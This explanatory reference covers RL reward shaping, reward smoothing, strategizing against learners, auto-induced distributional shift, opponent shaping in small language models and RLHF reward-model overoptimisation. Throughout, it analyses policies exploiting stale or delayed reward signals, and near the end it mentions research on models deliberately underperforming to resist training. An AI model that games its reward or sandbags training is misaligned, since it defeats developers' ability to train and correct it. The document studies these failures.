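The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy, and the final term goes to zero if the run never ends, γ < 1, and the potentials are bounded. Under those conditions, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Naik and colleagues point out that subtracting a fixed average reward is a special case, in which every state has a potential equal to that average divided by 1 − γ. A moving average fits the same pattern. With D = 1 − γ + γτ,

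r − b = ((1 − γ)/D) × r + γ × (new b)/D − (old b)/D.

So r − b is the true reward scaled down, plus potential-based shaping with a potential of b/D. As τ approaches zero, the scale approaches 1 and the potential approaches the one Naik and colleagues give. This potential depends on past rewards as well as the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. With clipping, unequal rates or division by σ, r − b no longer has this form, because the amount added on one step doesn't match the amount removed later.

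The final term also means that shaping can change the best policy if episodes end in states with different potentials, a 2017 result by Grześ cited in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). Setting the potential of every final state to zero restores the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But in a task that rewards only reaching a goal, all runs that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came. The 2023 paper therefore leaves final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

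*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the zero rule to exploration bonuses, which often change as the agent learns. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with showing in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on time as well as on the state, so the potential can change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving its potential throughout training, with final potentials set to zero.

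The guarantee holds only if the software uses the same number when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Suppose the potential measures how unfamiliar a room is, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The robot enters a room whose potential is 5, and the software then updates it to 2. If the robot receives 5 for entering but loses only 2 for leaving, it gains 3 points without picking up any litter. If the room's potential recovers while the robot is elsewhere, it can do this repeatedly. The robot is exploiting a delay, because the 5 was out of date by the time it left. With Devlin and Kudenko's version, the robot would lose the full 5 on leaving.

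A similar mismatch could arise in a replay buffer that mixes rewards computed from old and new potentials. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantees hold only under certain conditions when a system uses replay buffers, bootstrapped critics or reward normalisation.

Some changing bonuses have no equivalent that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a 2015 proposal by Harutyunyan and colleagues to convert any reward function into potential-based form, using potentials that also depend on the action. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion could change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training instead.

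### Smoothing a reward over time

Smoothing a reward raises a related problem. Instead of comparing the latest reward with an average, the designer gives the agent the average itself. Each reward then arrives in instalments. If r̃ is the smoothed reward and moves a fraction τ towards each new reward, starting from zero, then over an infinite horizon

discounted sum of r̃ = τR/(1 − γ + γτ).

This again multiplies every policy's return by the same positive number, so smoothing leaves the ranking unchanged.

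*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) smooths rewards to help *model-based* agents, which learn a model of their environment and plan or practise inside it. Such an agent needs to predict rewards, but the exact timing of rare ones is hard to predict. If a robot earns a large reward when a block touches a bin, for example, the images just before and after look almost identical. Predicting the reward one step early produces two errors, a false reward and a missed one, so the reward model can reduce its error by never predicting the reward. Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3, a leading model-based algorithm at the time, missed many rare rewards in this way.

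DreamSmooth replaces the rewards in each new run with smoothed ones before storing the run, so the agent never trains on the originals. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards preserves the best policy. Let f₀, f₁, …, f_L be the shares of each reward that the agent receives 0, 1, …, L steps later, adding up to 1. To make up for discounting, the theorem enlarges an instalment that arrives k steps late by a factor of γ^(−k). The smoothed reward then equals the original plus potential-based shaping. Their potential has a long formula, but it simplifies to

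Φ = −(the total of earlier rewards that the agent has yet to receive),

with each part enlarged in the same way. When the robot earns a reward, the unpaid part lowers the potential, and later instalments bring it back up.

Lee and colleagues' proof uses states that contain the whole history, since an agent that doesn't remember the past can't tell which earlier event produced a smoothed reward and might credit whatever it is doing when the reward arrives. Smoothing still helped in practice when they tested MBPO, a model-based algorithm without access to earlier states. Starting from recorded demonstrations, MBPO learned the first of a series of tasks with a simulated hand only when they smoothed the rewards.

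### Penalties that never arrive

The theorem places no condition on how episodes end, but its proof cites the 1999 result, which requires a final potential of zero in episodic tasks. Here the final potential is zero only if the agent has received every instalment, so the theorem doesn't cover episodes that end before the last instalment. In those episodes, the agent doesn't receive any remaining rewards or penalties.

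Suppose the robot picks up 3 pieces of litter and, ten steps later, falls down a staircase, which loses it 10 points and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted, and τ is 0.1.

| Event | True reward | Received before the run ends | Never received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter | +3 | +2.06 | +0.94 |
| Fall | −10 | −1.00 | −9.00 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **+1.06** | **−8.06** |

The reward for the litter accumulates over 11 steps, so the robot receives 3 × (1 − 0.9¹¹), or 2.06. The penalty for the fall accumulates over only one. If the alternative is to stay at the dock for a true return of zero, training on the smoothed reward favours the route that ends in the fall. The policy exploits only the delay, since each event would count correctly if the run lasted long enough.

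The sign changes only when τ is below about 0.29. Lee and colleagues used a setting of 0.3 in most tasks, but their code applies this weight to the *old* smoothed value, so the newest reward gets 0.7. The robot would then score about −4.0 instead of −7, which still discourages the fall. The formula in their appendix instead gives the newest reward a weight of 0.3, in which case the robot would score −0.06 and the two routes would be almost equal. If the last step also delivered all the reward that smoothing had held back, the total would return to −7 in every case.

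### Smoothing with future rewards

Lee and colleagues also tried symmetric smoothing, which spreads each reward over the steps before and after it. They acknowledge that the shaping proof doesn't cover this, because the smoothed reward depends on what the policy does later. They offer what they call an intuitive argument that smoothing leaves the discounted sum of rewards unchanged over any run. If so, a policy that maximises the smoothed sum also maximises the original one.

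The smoothed and original rewards have matching sums in the middle of a long run but not always near its ends. The smoothing function repeats the final reward for steps beyond the end. With the nine-step window that Lee and colleagues used for uniform smoothing, the final reward counts 15/9 times and the one before it only 6/9 times. A final penalty of 10 would therefore count as 16.7, whereas past-only smoothing would understate it.

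A policy can also exploit reward that is given before the task is finished. A reward model trained on runs in which the robot always picks up the litter it approaches will predict some reward for the approach alone. If the policy then changes so that the robot hovers nearby without picking anything up, the model will keep predicting that reward until it is trained on the new runs.

In the experiments, smoothing mostly improved real performance. Lee and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with and without smoothing on three tasks that give large rewards for completing subtasks: a robot arm at a desk, a simulated hand that turns a block, and a wheel loader that moves rocks. Over three runs per task, both symmetric versions clearly outperformed the original algorithm. Past-only smoothing also helped, but less. On the arm task, a larger reward model made almost no difference, and training more often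 on sequences with rare rewards helped less than smoothing did. On standard control tasks and Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict, smoothing made little difference.

The exception was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. Symmetric smoothing made reward predictions more accurate for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but the agents performed worse than without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspected false positives, meaning predictions of reward where there was none. To test this, they compared three uniform windows. Agents performed best with the window that used only past rewards, second best with the symmetric window, and worst with the window that used only future rewards. The two windows that included future rewards also produced more false positives.

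This fits the idea that the policy was pursuing rewards that existed only in the model's predictions. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare each policy's predicted return with its true return, so the agents may instead have learned less because the predictions were noisier. The arm and hand tasks provide little evidence about the staircase problem. They have fixed lengths and give a 300-point bonus for each completed subtask, so there is no large final penalty to escape.

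### Smoothing across states

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, reported harm from smoothing negative rewards, but their algorithm, FLEXplore, smooths across similar states rather than over time. It trains the reward model to give similar predictions for a high-reward state and slightly altered versions of it. This widens the region where the model predicts high reward and is meant to keep the agent from settling on a poor policy too early. The smoothing doesn't delay rewards, so the identities above don't apply.

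Wang and colleagues tested FLEXplore on six tasks in which each action combines a choice, such as kicking a ball, with a number, such as the direction. Smoothing raised the average score in five of them when it began only after the reward model had become reasonably accurate. In the most complex task, moving to a target with eight actuators, the average was 6.22 with smoothing and 6.43 without. They call the effect harmful and suggest that smoothing negative rewards draws the agent towards bad states. But the reported spreads are ±6.10 and ±8.22, so a difference of 0.21 could easily be chance.

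The explanation also has a gap. FLEXplore's smoothing penalty depends only on the difference between two predicted rewards, so subtracting a constant from every reward wouldn't change the penalty, even if it made them all negative. But in the staircase example, the penalty's sign matters because the robot escapes most of a loss.

There is stronger evidence that smoothing an inaccurate reward model does harm. When Wang and colleagues applied smoothing from the start of training, the average score was −10.29 in a target-catching task, compared with 8.12 without smoothing, and −36.28 in the task with eight actuators, compared with 6.43. They attribute this to early errors in the reward model, which let the agent receive positive predicted rewards for wrong actions.

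## Can a policy profit by steering an estimate over many updates?

Game theorists have studied a similar question, in which one player repeatedly plays a game against an opponent that learns from averages of past play. The first player can push those averages in one direction, then switch strategy and profit until the averages catch up. A reinforcement learning policy could in principle do the same to a moving average or a critic. However, most training methods give a policy no credit for how its behaviour affects later updates, so they are unlikely to find such a strategy.

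### Leading a slow learner

Suppose two players repeat the same game for T rounds. One player, the *learner*, chooses its actions by a fixed learning rule. The other, the *optimiser*, knows this rule and plans around it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studied how much the optimiser can earn when the learner is *mean-based*, meaning it favours the action that has done best on average so far.

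Formally, the learner adds up what each action would have earned in every round so far, including rounds when it played something else. The learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total is more than γT behind another's, it plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds. It is mean-based if γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. One example is multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to a constant times its total.

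An optimising auctioneer can exploit a bidder that favours whichever bids have earned the most in total so far. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes a strategy for this that Braverman and colleagues published in 2018. The auctioneer starts with low prices, which make aggressive bidding profitable, and later raises them. A mean-based bidder keeps bidding aggressively because aggressive bids built up a large total payoff early on.

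Deng and colleagues give a smaller example. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus, which they set to √γ. (Worked examples and derivations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

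Suppose the optimiser commits to playing Bottom with a fixed probability, and the learner responds with the action that gives it the highest average reward. If the probability is above ½, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 points per round. If it is ½ or less, no response gives the optimiser more than 0 on average. The best fixed commitment therefore gives the optimiser 0 per round. Game theorists call this the *Stackelberg value*, and *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses it as the benchmark for an optimiser's performance.

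The optimiser can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. If T = 10,000 and the learner always plays the action with the highest total, Left's total reaches 500 in the first half while Mid's falls to −5,000. After the switch, Left loses a point per round, so after 500 rounds it falls behind Right, whose total is always 0. Mid gains a point per round but only gets back to 0 at the end of the game.

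| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | +500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | +9,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+9,000** | **0** |

The optimiser averages 0.9 points per round, compared with 0 for the best fixed commitment. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against any mean-based learner, and that the average approaches 1 as the game gets longer and the bonus shrinks.

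This profit depends on the learner adapting slowly. A learner that responded only to the previous round would answer Bottom with Mid, and the optimiser would lose 2 points per round for almost the whole second half.

### Predictable or exploited?

The learner in this example could not have done better by playing any single action throughout. Mid and Right would each have earned 0 over the whole game, and Left would have earned −4,500. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight, so the regret here is zero.

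Durmann and Kleber show that any mean-based learner's regret in this game grows more slowly than T. They conclude that such learners are more predictable than others but not necessarily exploitable. They also cite work on other games in which both players benefit.

A learner can still do badly when averages change slowly. In another of Durmann and Kleber's examples, two actions alternate in giving a reward of 1, except that the first reward is only ½. The action with the higher total then changes after every round, so a learner that follows the higher total always picks the action that is about to give nothing. Sticking with either action would have earned about T/2 over T rounds.

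Low regret is also a weak standard. In the 10,000-round game, a learner that switched to Mid as soon as the optimiser changed course would have earned 5,500 points. *Swap regret*, a stricter standard, measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner 4,500 points.

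Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the optimiser can't average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value over a long game. If the learner has only low ordinary regret, the same limit holds when it has just two actions or when the players' payoffs always sum to a constant. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the best fixed commitment is optimal against learners with low swap regret but may not be against learners with only low ordinary regret.

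Even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can make a small profit from a learner's delayed response to changing play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, call this profit *active surplus*. For a fixed game and a common family of learners, it is on the order of ηT, where η is the learner's step size and T is the number of rounds. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 points, or 0.01 per round.

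### How hard is it to plan the steering?

Deng and colleagues describe the optimiser's task as a control problem. The learner's state is the total for each of its actions, and each round changes this state a little. The optimiser has to choose a path through regions where the learner plays different actions. They leave open how to find the best path.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every efficient method for planning against multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, in the players' payoffs.

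An earlier hardness result, from 2024, ruled out only getting within a constant of the best plan's total. Its learner played the action with the highest total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis later extended the 2025 result to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem stays hard even if the optimiser can randomise its actions in each round and only has to match the best non-randomised plan.

These results offer little protection in practice because they concern the hardest cases, in games whose number of actions grows with T. A profitable plan can be simple, such as playing Top and then Bottom. Assos and colleagues list cases that researchers have solved efficiently, including games with two actions per player, learners with a small memory, and some auctions and contracts.

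### A critic is not an opponent

As with the learner, past data determine the current state of a moving average or critic, the policy produces much of that data, and anyone who knows the update rule can predict how the estimate will move.

One difference is that a mean-based learner gives the first round as much weight as the latest, so half a game of Top takes about half a game to undo, while an exponential moving average gives older rounds steadily less weight. Suppose the learner in Deng and colleagues' game uses moving averages with τ = 0.005 instead of totals, and the optimiser switches to Bottom after a long spell of Top. Right then has the highest average from about the 20th round after the switch to the 138th, and the optimiser gains about 238 points. To do this again, it would first have to play Top against Right for about 340 rounds, losing 680 points.

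So in this game the optimiser can gain from the trick only once, however long the game lasts. Forgetting doesn't protect a learner in every game, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best response to the average of its opponent's recent moves loses every round to an optimiser that can predict its next move.

A more basic difference is that a critic has no payoff of its own. The learner chooses an action that helps determine the optimiser's payoff. A critic only outputs a prediction and is trained to reduce its error. The theorems about regret therefore don't apply to it directly.

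A low estimate from the critic also doesn't reduce the policy's reward. The analogy is closer when the designer subtracts a moving average from the reward itself.

The optimiser also knows the learner's rule and can plan the whole game in advance. A policy would have to find the plan by trial and error, which is possible only if training reinforces the early steps that sacrifice reward.

### Why an ordinary update gives no credit

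Suppose the cleaning robot either works for a whole run, which gives r = 1, or idles for the whole run, which gives r = 0. Its training reward is the clipped score from the previous section, max(0, r − b), but b is now updated only between runs. If b is a slow average, it again settles near p, the share of runs in which the robot works. The long-run average score is then about p(1 − p), which is highest when the robot idles in half of its runs.

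An ordinary policy gradient update treats b as fixed. The expected score of a run is then p(1 − b), which rises with p at a rate of 1 − b. With b equal to p,

slope that the update follows = 1 − p,

slope of the long-run score = 1 − 2p.

The −p missing from the update's slope comes from the effect that working now has on later averages. At p = 0.8, the update's slope is +0.2, so it makes the robot work more, while the long-run slope is −0.6. Ordinary training therefore leads towards a robot that always works, which picks up the most litter.

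Raising the discount factor wouldn't change this, because the return still excludes rewards after the end of the run. The policy could start to idle by chance, but the update would treat the idle run as a loss and make idling less likely.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reviews several methods that restore the missing term, letting an agent influence how other agents learn. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018, an agent includes the other agent's update when calculating its own gradient. LOLA assumes the agent knows the other's learning rule, relies on noisy higher-order derivatives, and counts only the immediate effect on the other agent's update.

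Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, instead treats a series of episodes as one long game. The other agents learn between episodes, and an outer agent learns to influence how they learn by setting the policy of an inner agent. A later method, SHAPER, replaces the two agents with a single network that remembers earlier episodes. It trains on rewards from the whole series, so it can learn to give up reward in the first episode to gain more in later ones.

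An outer loop that selects among several training runs can also reward steering, even if the updates within each run don't. In the robot's case, an outer loop that ranked policies by long-run clipped score would rank one that idles half the time above one that always works. Ranking them by the amount of litter collected would remove this advantage.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a past self

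Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several learning algorithms for this kind of behaviour. They call it *auto-induced distributional shift* when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it. They built tasks so simple that an algorithm should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

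In the main test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Always cooperating earns the most in the long run, unlike in the game that Einhorn's transformer played.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next step. An agent that cooperates with probability c averages (c − 1)/2 points per step, so it does best by always cooperating. But Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which makes the current step's reward the agent's only objective. An algorithm passed if its agent learned to defect and failed if the agent mostly cooperated.

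In the test, as in steering an estimate, the agent gives up reward now to change something that affects its later reward, although the test contains no lagged critic.

REINFORCE passed almost every time, but it often failed when combined with *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20% and, in this case, randomly alters the agents' learning rates. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals. The reward and discount factor were the same with and without population-based training.

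Longer time horizons can explain part of this. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, when it evaluated agents on a single reward.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it tends to have a higher reward. They illustrate this with five cooperating agents, each earning 0. If one starts to defect, it earns +0.5, and the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the first defector earns −0.5 and the second earns +0.5, so the outer loop replaces the first with a copy of the second.

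Defection doesn't spread in this example. On the next step, both defectors earn −0.5 while the other three agents still earn 0, so the outer loop begins replacing defectors with cooperators. A new cooperator earns −1 on its first step because it inherits a defection, but another cooperator replaces it. Without further random changes, all five agents soon cooperate again.

### When Q-learning cooperates

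Q-learning can also fail without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a version that ignored the previous action, used a discount factor of zero, and kept a plain average of the rewards for each action. It chose the action with the higher average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Some of these agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

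To get this result, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row, with a reward of −0.5, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without an initialisation of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

The slow averages help explain why cooperation lasted. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns +0.5 and raises the average for defecting. Once this average is higher, the agent switches to defecting. It then plays against its own defections and earns −0.5, so the average for defecting falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

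In the runs that failed, both averages hovered around −0.07. From this we can work out how often the agent cooperated. Cooperating earns −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so about 7% of cooperations must have followed a defection. Defecting earns +0.5 after a cooperation and −0.5 otherwise, so about 43% of defections must have followed a cooperation. The agent switches equally often in each direction, apart from at most one switch. If c is the share of steps on which it cooperates,

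0.07c = 0.43(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.86. This agrees with the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed in several failed runs.

This is steering only in a loose sense. The agent's behaviour keeps moving its estimates in a way that sustains cooperation, but no update credits the behaviour for that effect. The agent also earns more in the long run than it would by always defecting, but it fails to follow the designer's instruction to maximise immediate reward.

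### Prediction and recommendation

The same paper includes a test without reinforcement learning. A model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step. Predicting above 0.5 raises the current expected squared error by at least 0.25 and lowers the next step's by the first number's usual variance, σ², so it reduces total error over time if σ² is large enough. Ordinary training passed this test too, while population-based training often failed.

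Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster.

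Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the shift. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but below that level they caused less. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change in users, so it shows that an outer loop can increase such effects but doesn't show how large they are on real services.

### Swapping learners between environments

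Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. If 20 agents train in 20 copies of an environment, for example, each agent moves to the next copy after every step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to a rival, the next agent to enter that copy, so an outer loop that compares agents no longer favours cooperation.

Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline level in both small tests. It also kept any Q-learning run from settling on mostly cooperating. The exception was population-based training with 10 agents and one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

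In the news simulation, swapping didn't significantly reduce the changes in users when the recommenders used population-based training. Without that outer loop, swapping mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this task because the simulated audiences become different from one another, and a recommender may need to behave differently with each one.

Swapping would also fail if all the environments shared one moving average, because an agent that lowered the average would still benefit after moving. Each environment would need its own average that stayed with that environment when the agent moved.

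The method also relies on competition between different agents. If copies of one policy occupy all the environments, each copy inherits the benefit another left behind. Their average score is the same as without swapping, so an outer loop that compares whole groups of copies would still favour cooperation.

### Tests with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. Updates based on that reward give a response no credit for its effect on later training. In 2025, they tested what happens when the rewarded period covers several updates of another model.

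Pairs of small language models were trained with PPO to play simple repeated games. In the baseline, both models updated after every 20-round episode and could see only the game's rules and the latest pair of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers then turned one of the models into a *shaper*. It also received a running count, kept across episodes, of how often each pair of moves had occurred. Its opponent still updated after every episode, but the shaper updated only after five, to maximise its total reward across all five.

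Across five random seeds, the shaper steered its opponent towards outcomes that favoured the shaper in three competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In two cooperative games, shaping improved coordination and raised the models' collective reward.

This shows that even a small language model can learn to influence another learner's updates when training rewards it for doing so. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its longer rewarded period. It also doesn't show exploitation in the sense used here, because the shaper steered another policy rather than an estimate of its own performance, and the reward it gained in the competitive games was real.

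*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post that shares an author with the 2020 tests, proposes applying them directly to language models but reports no results. A model is "consequence-blind" if it doesn't act to influence its environment for later benefit.

The hard part is telling the model that only the current step counts. A prompt could do this, but whether the model cooperates might then depend on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with the model. Related research, including *Exploration Hacking*, examines whether models can resist training by deliberately underperforming.

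A model could pass because it recognised the test, especially since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. As a commenter pointed out, it might also fail only because it is imitating people who plan ahead. Someone in the discussion suggested running the test in an invented language, far enough from the training data that simple imitation wouldn't explain the result.

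## What goes out of date when language models are trained, and is it exploited?

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the policy can move away from both the reward model and the reference policy that guide it. The reward model learned from an earlier policy's outputs, so its scores become less reliable as the outputs change, and simulations show policies exploiting this. A reference policy that follows the trained policy causes a different problem, because it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far. (Worked examples and derivations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

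### Why a reward model goes out of date

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which of each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, they train the policy to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is normally the fine-tuned model.

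The reward model's training assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the reward. If A's reward is 1 point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time.

Suppose a summary's quality depends only on its length x in words and equals −(x − 50)²/100, so 50 words is best. The first policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words. Over that range, quality rises by an average of 0.4 points per extra word, so a reward model that can only add a fixed number of points per word learns to add roughly 0.4. The policy then learns to write 80-word summaries. The reward model gives an 80-word summary about 20 points more than a 30-word one, but its true quality is 5 points lower.

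If the policy stopped changing, a moving average would catch up as new observations came in, but the reward model's error would remain because it gets no new judgements. That error depends on how far the policy's outputs have moved from the ones people judged, not on how long ago people judged them. If the policy went back to writing 30 words, the reward model would be as accurate as before.

Refitting removes only part of the error. A reward model refitted to summaries of 70 to 90 words would learn a slope of about −0.6 and push the policy towards shorter summaries. But its score would keep rising as summaries shrank to zero words, so it would be accurate only for lengths near 70 to 90 words.

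Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people would see stagnates or falls. The policy is then raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Reweighting the old judgements

More judgements of the same kind can't fix the summary example, because the slope between 20 and 40 words stays at 0.4 however many pairs people compare. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same point more generally. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Here the right answer is the reward model that best predicts people's choices between the current policy's outputs, but the usual reward model converges to the best predictor for the first policy's outputs. The two match before the first policy update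 and generally differ after it. The policy gradient is then generally inconsistent too, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. If the example's reward model could fit curves, unlimited data from 20 to 40 words would reveal the peak at 50. But with limited data, even a flexible reward model may extrapolate badly.

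The remedy is importance weighting, which an earlier section described for policy gradients. Ackermann and colleagues apply it to the reward model's training. If π₁ is the first policy and π the current one, a pair of responses A and B gets the weight

π(A)/π₁(A) × π(B)/π₁(B).

People's choice between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy produced them, so that part of the probability cancels and the old judgements can be reused. Reweighting them adds noise, though. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

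Weights also can't supply missing data. In the summary example, they could at most emphasise the 40-word summaries, where the slope is 0.2. That is closer than 0.4 to the true slope at 80 words, but it still has the wrong sign.

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. After each stage, they refit the reward model with new weights, make the current policy the new reference, and reset the value network and the optimiser. They first tried this on a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network. Without refitting, the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. With reweighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best one in three stages.

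The language-model experiments used a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of people. Its judgements train a smaller reward model, and it also scores the final policy. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than the one in the dataset.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
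| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and each other row comes from a single run. The method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when the judge was the language model GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model.

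It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in the language experiments to control noise. At that power, a pair that has become e^100 times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight, so the refitted reward model was trained on almost the same objective as the original. Changing the power to 0.03, which would leave such a pair only 5% of its weight, made no clear difference to the results.

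An ablation suggests instead that most of the gain comes from moving the reference. In single runs on the summary task, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value network and optimiser gave 60.0%, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 points of the three-stage method's 12.1-point gain over ordinary training. The remaining 4.2 may come from the corrected reward model, but win rates on this task vary by 2 or 3 points between runs.

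Refitting more often also gave worse results. The policy did better with 100,000 samples between refits than with 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network, which restarts with each refit, needs time to become accurate. As with target networks, updating estimates more often can add more error from noise than it removes by reducing delay.

### Asking for new judgements

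The more direct remedy, called iterated RLHF, is to collect judgements of the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model to them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether this ends overoptimisation or only postpones it.

They also used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 million parameters was trained on these choices. A policy with 410 million parameters was then trained on that reward model's scores for 6,000 PPO steps. Most designs had eight runs.

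They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the original fine-tuned model. This is the average of ln(π(response)/π₁(response)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are the same.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model in each later round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with each round, but only slightly after the third. Every design still had some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

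Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the mismatch grew again after the policy moved past the kind of outputs in the latest data, and it grew fastest in the first round. This fits the account above, in which the error depends on how far the policy's outputs are from the judged ones.

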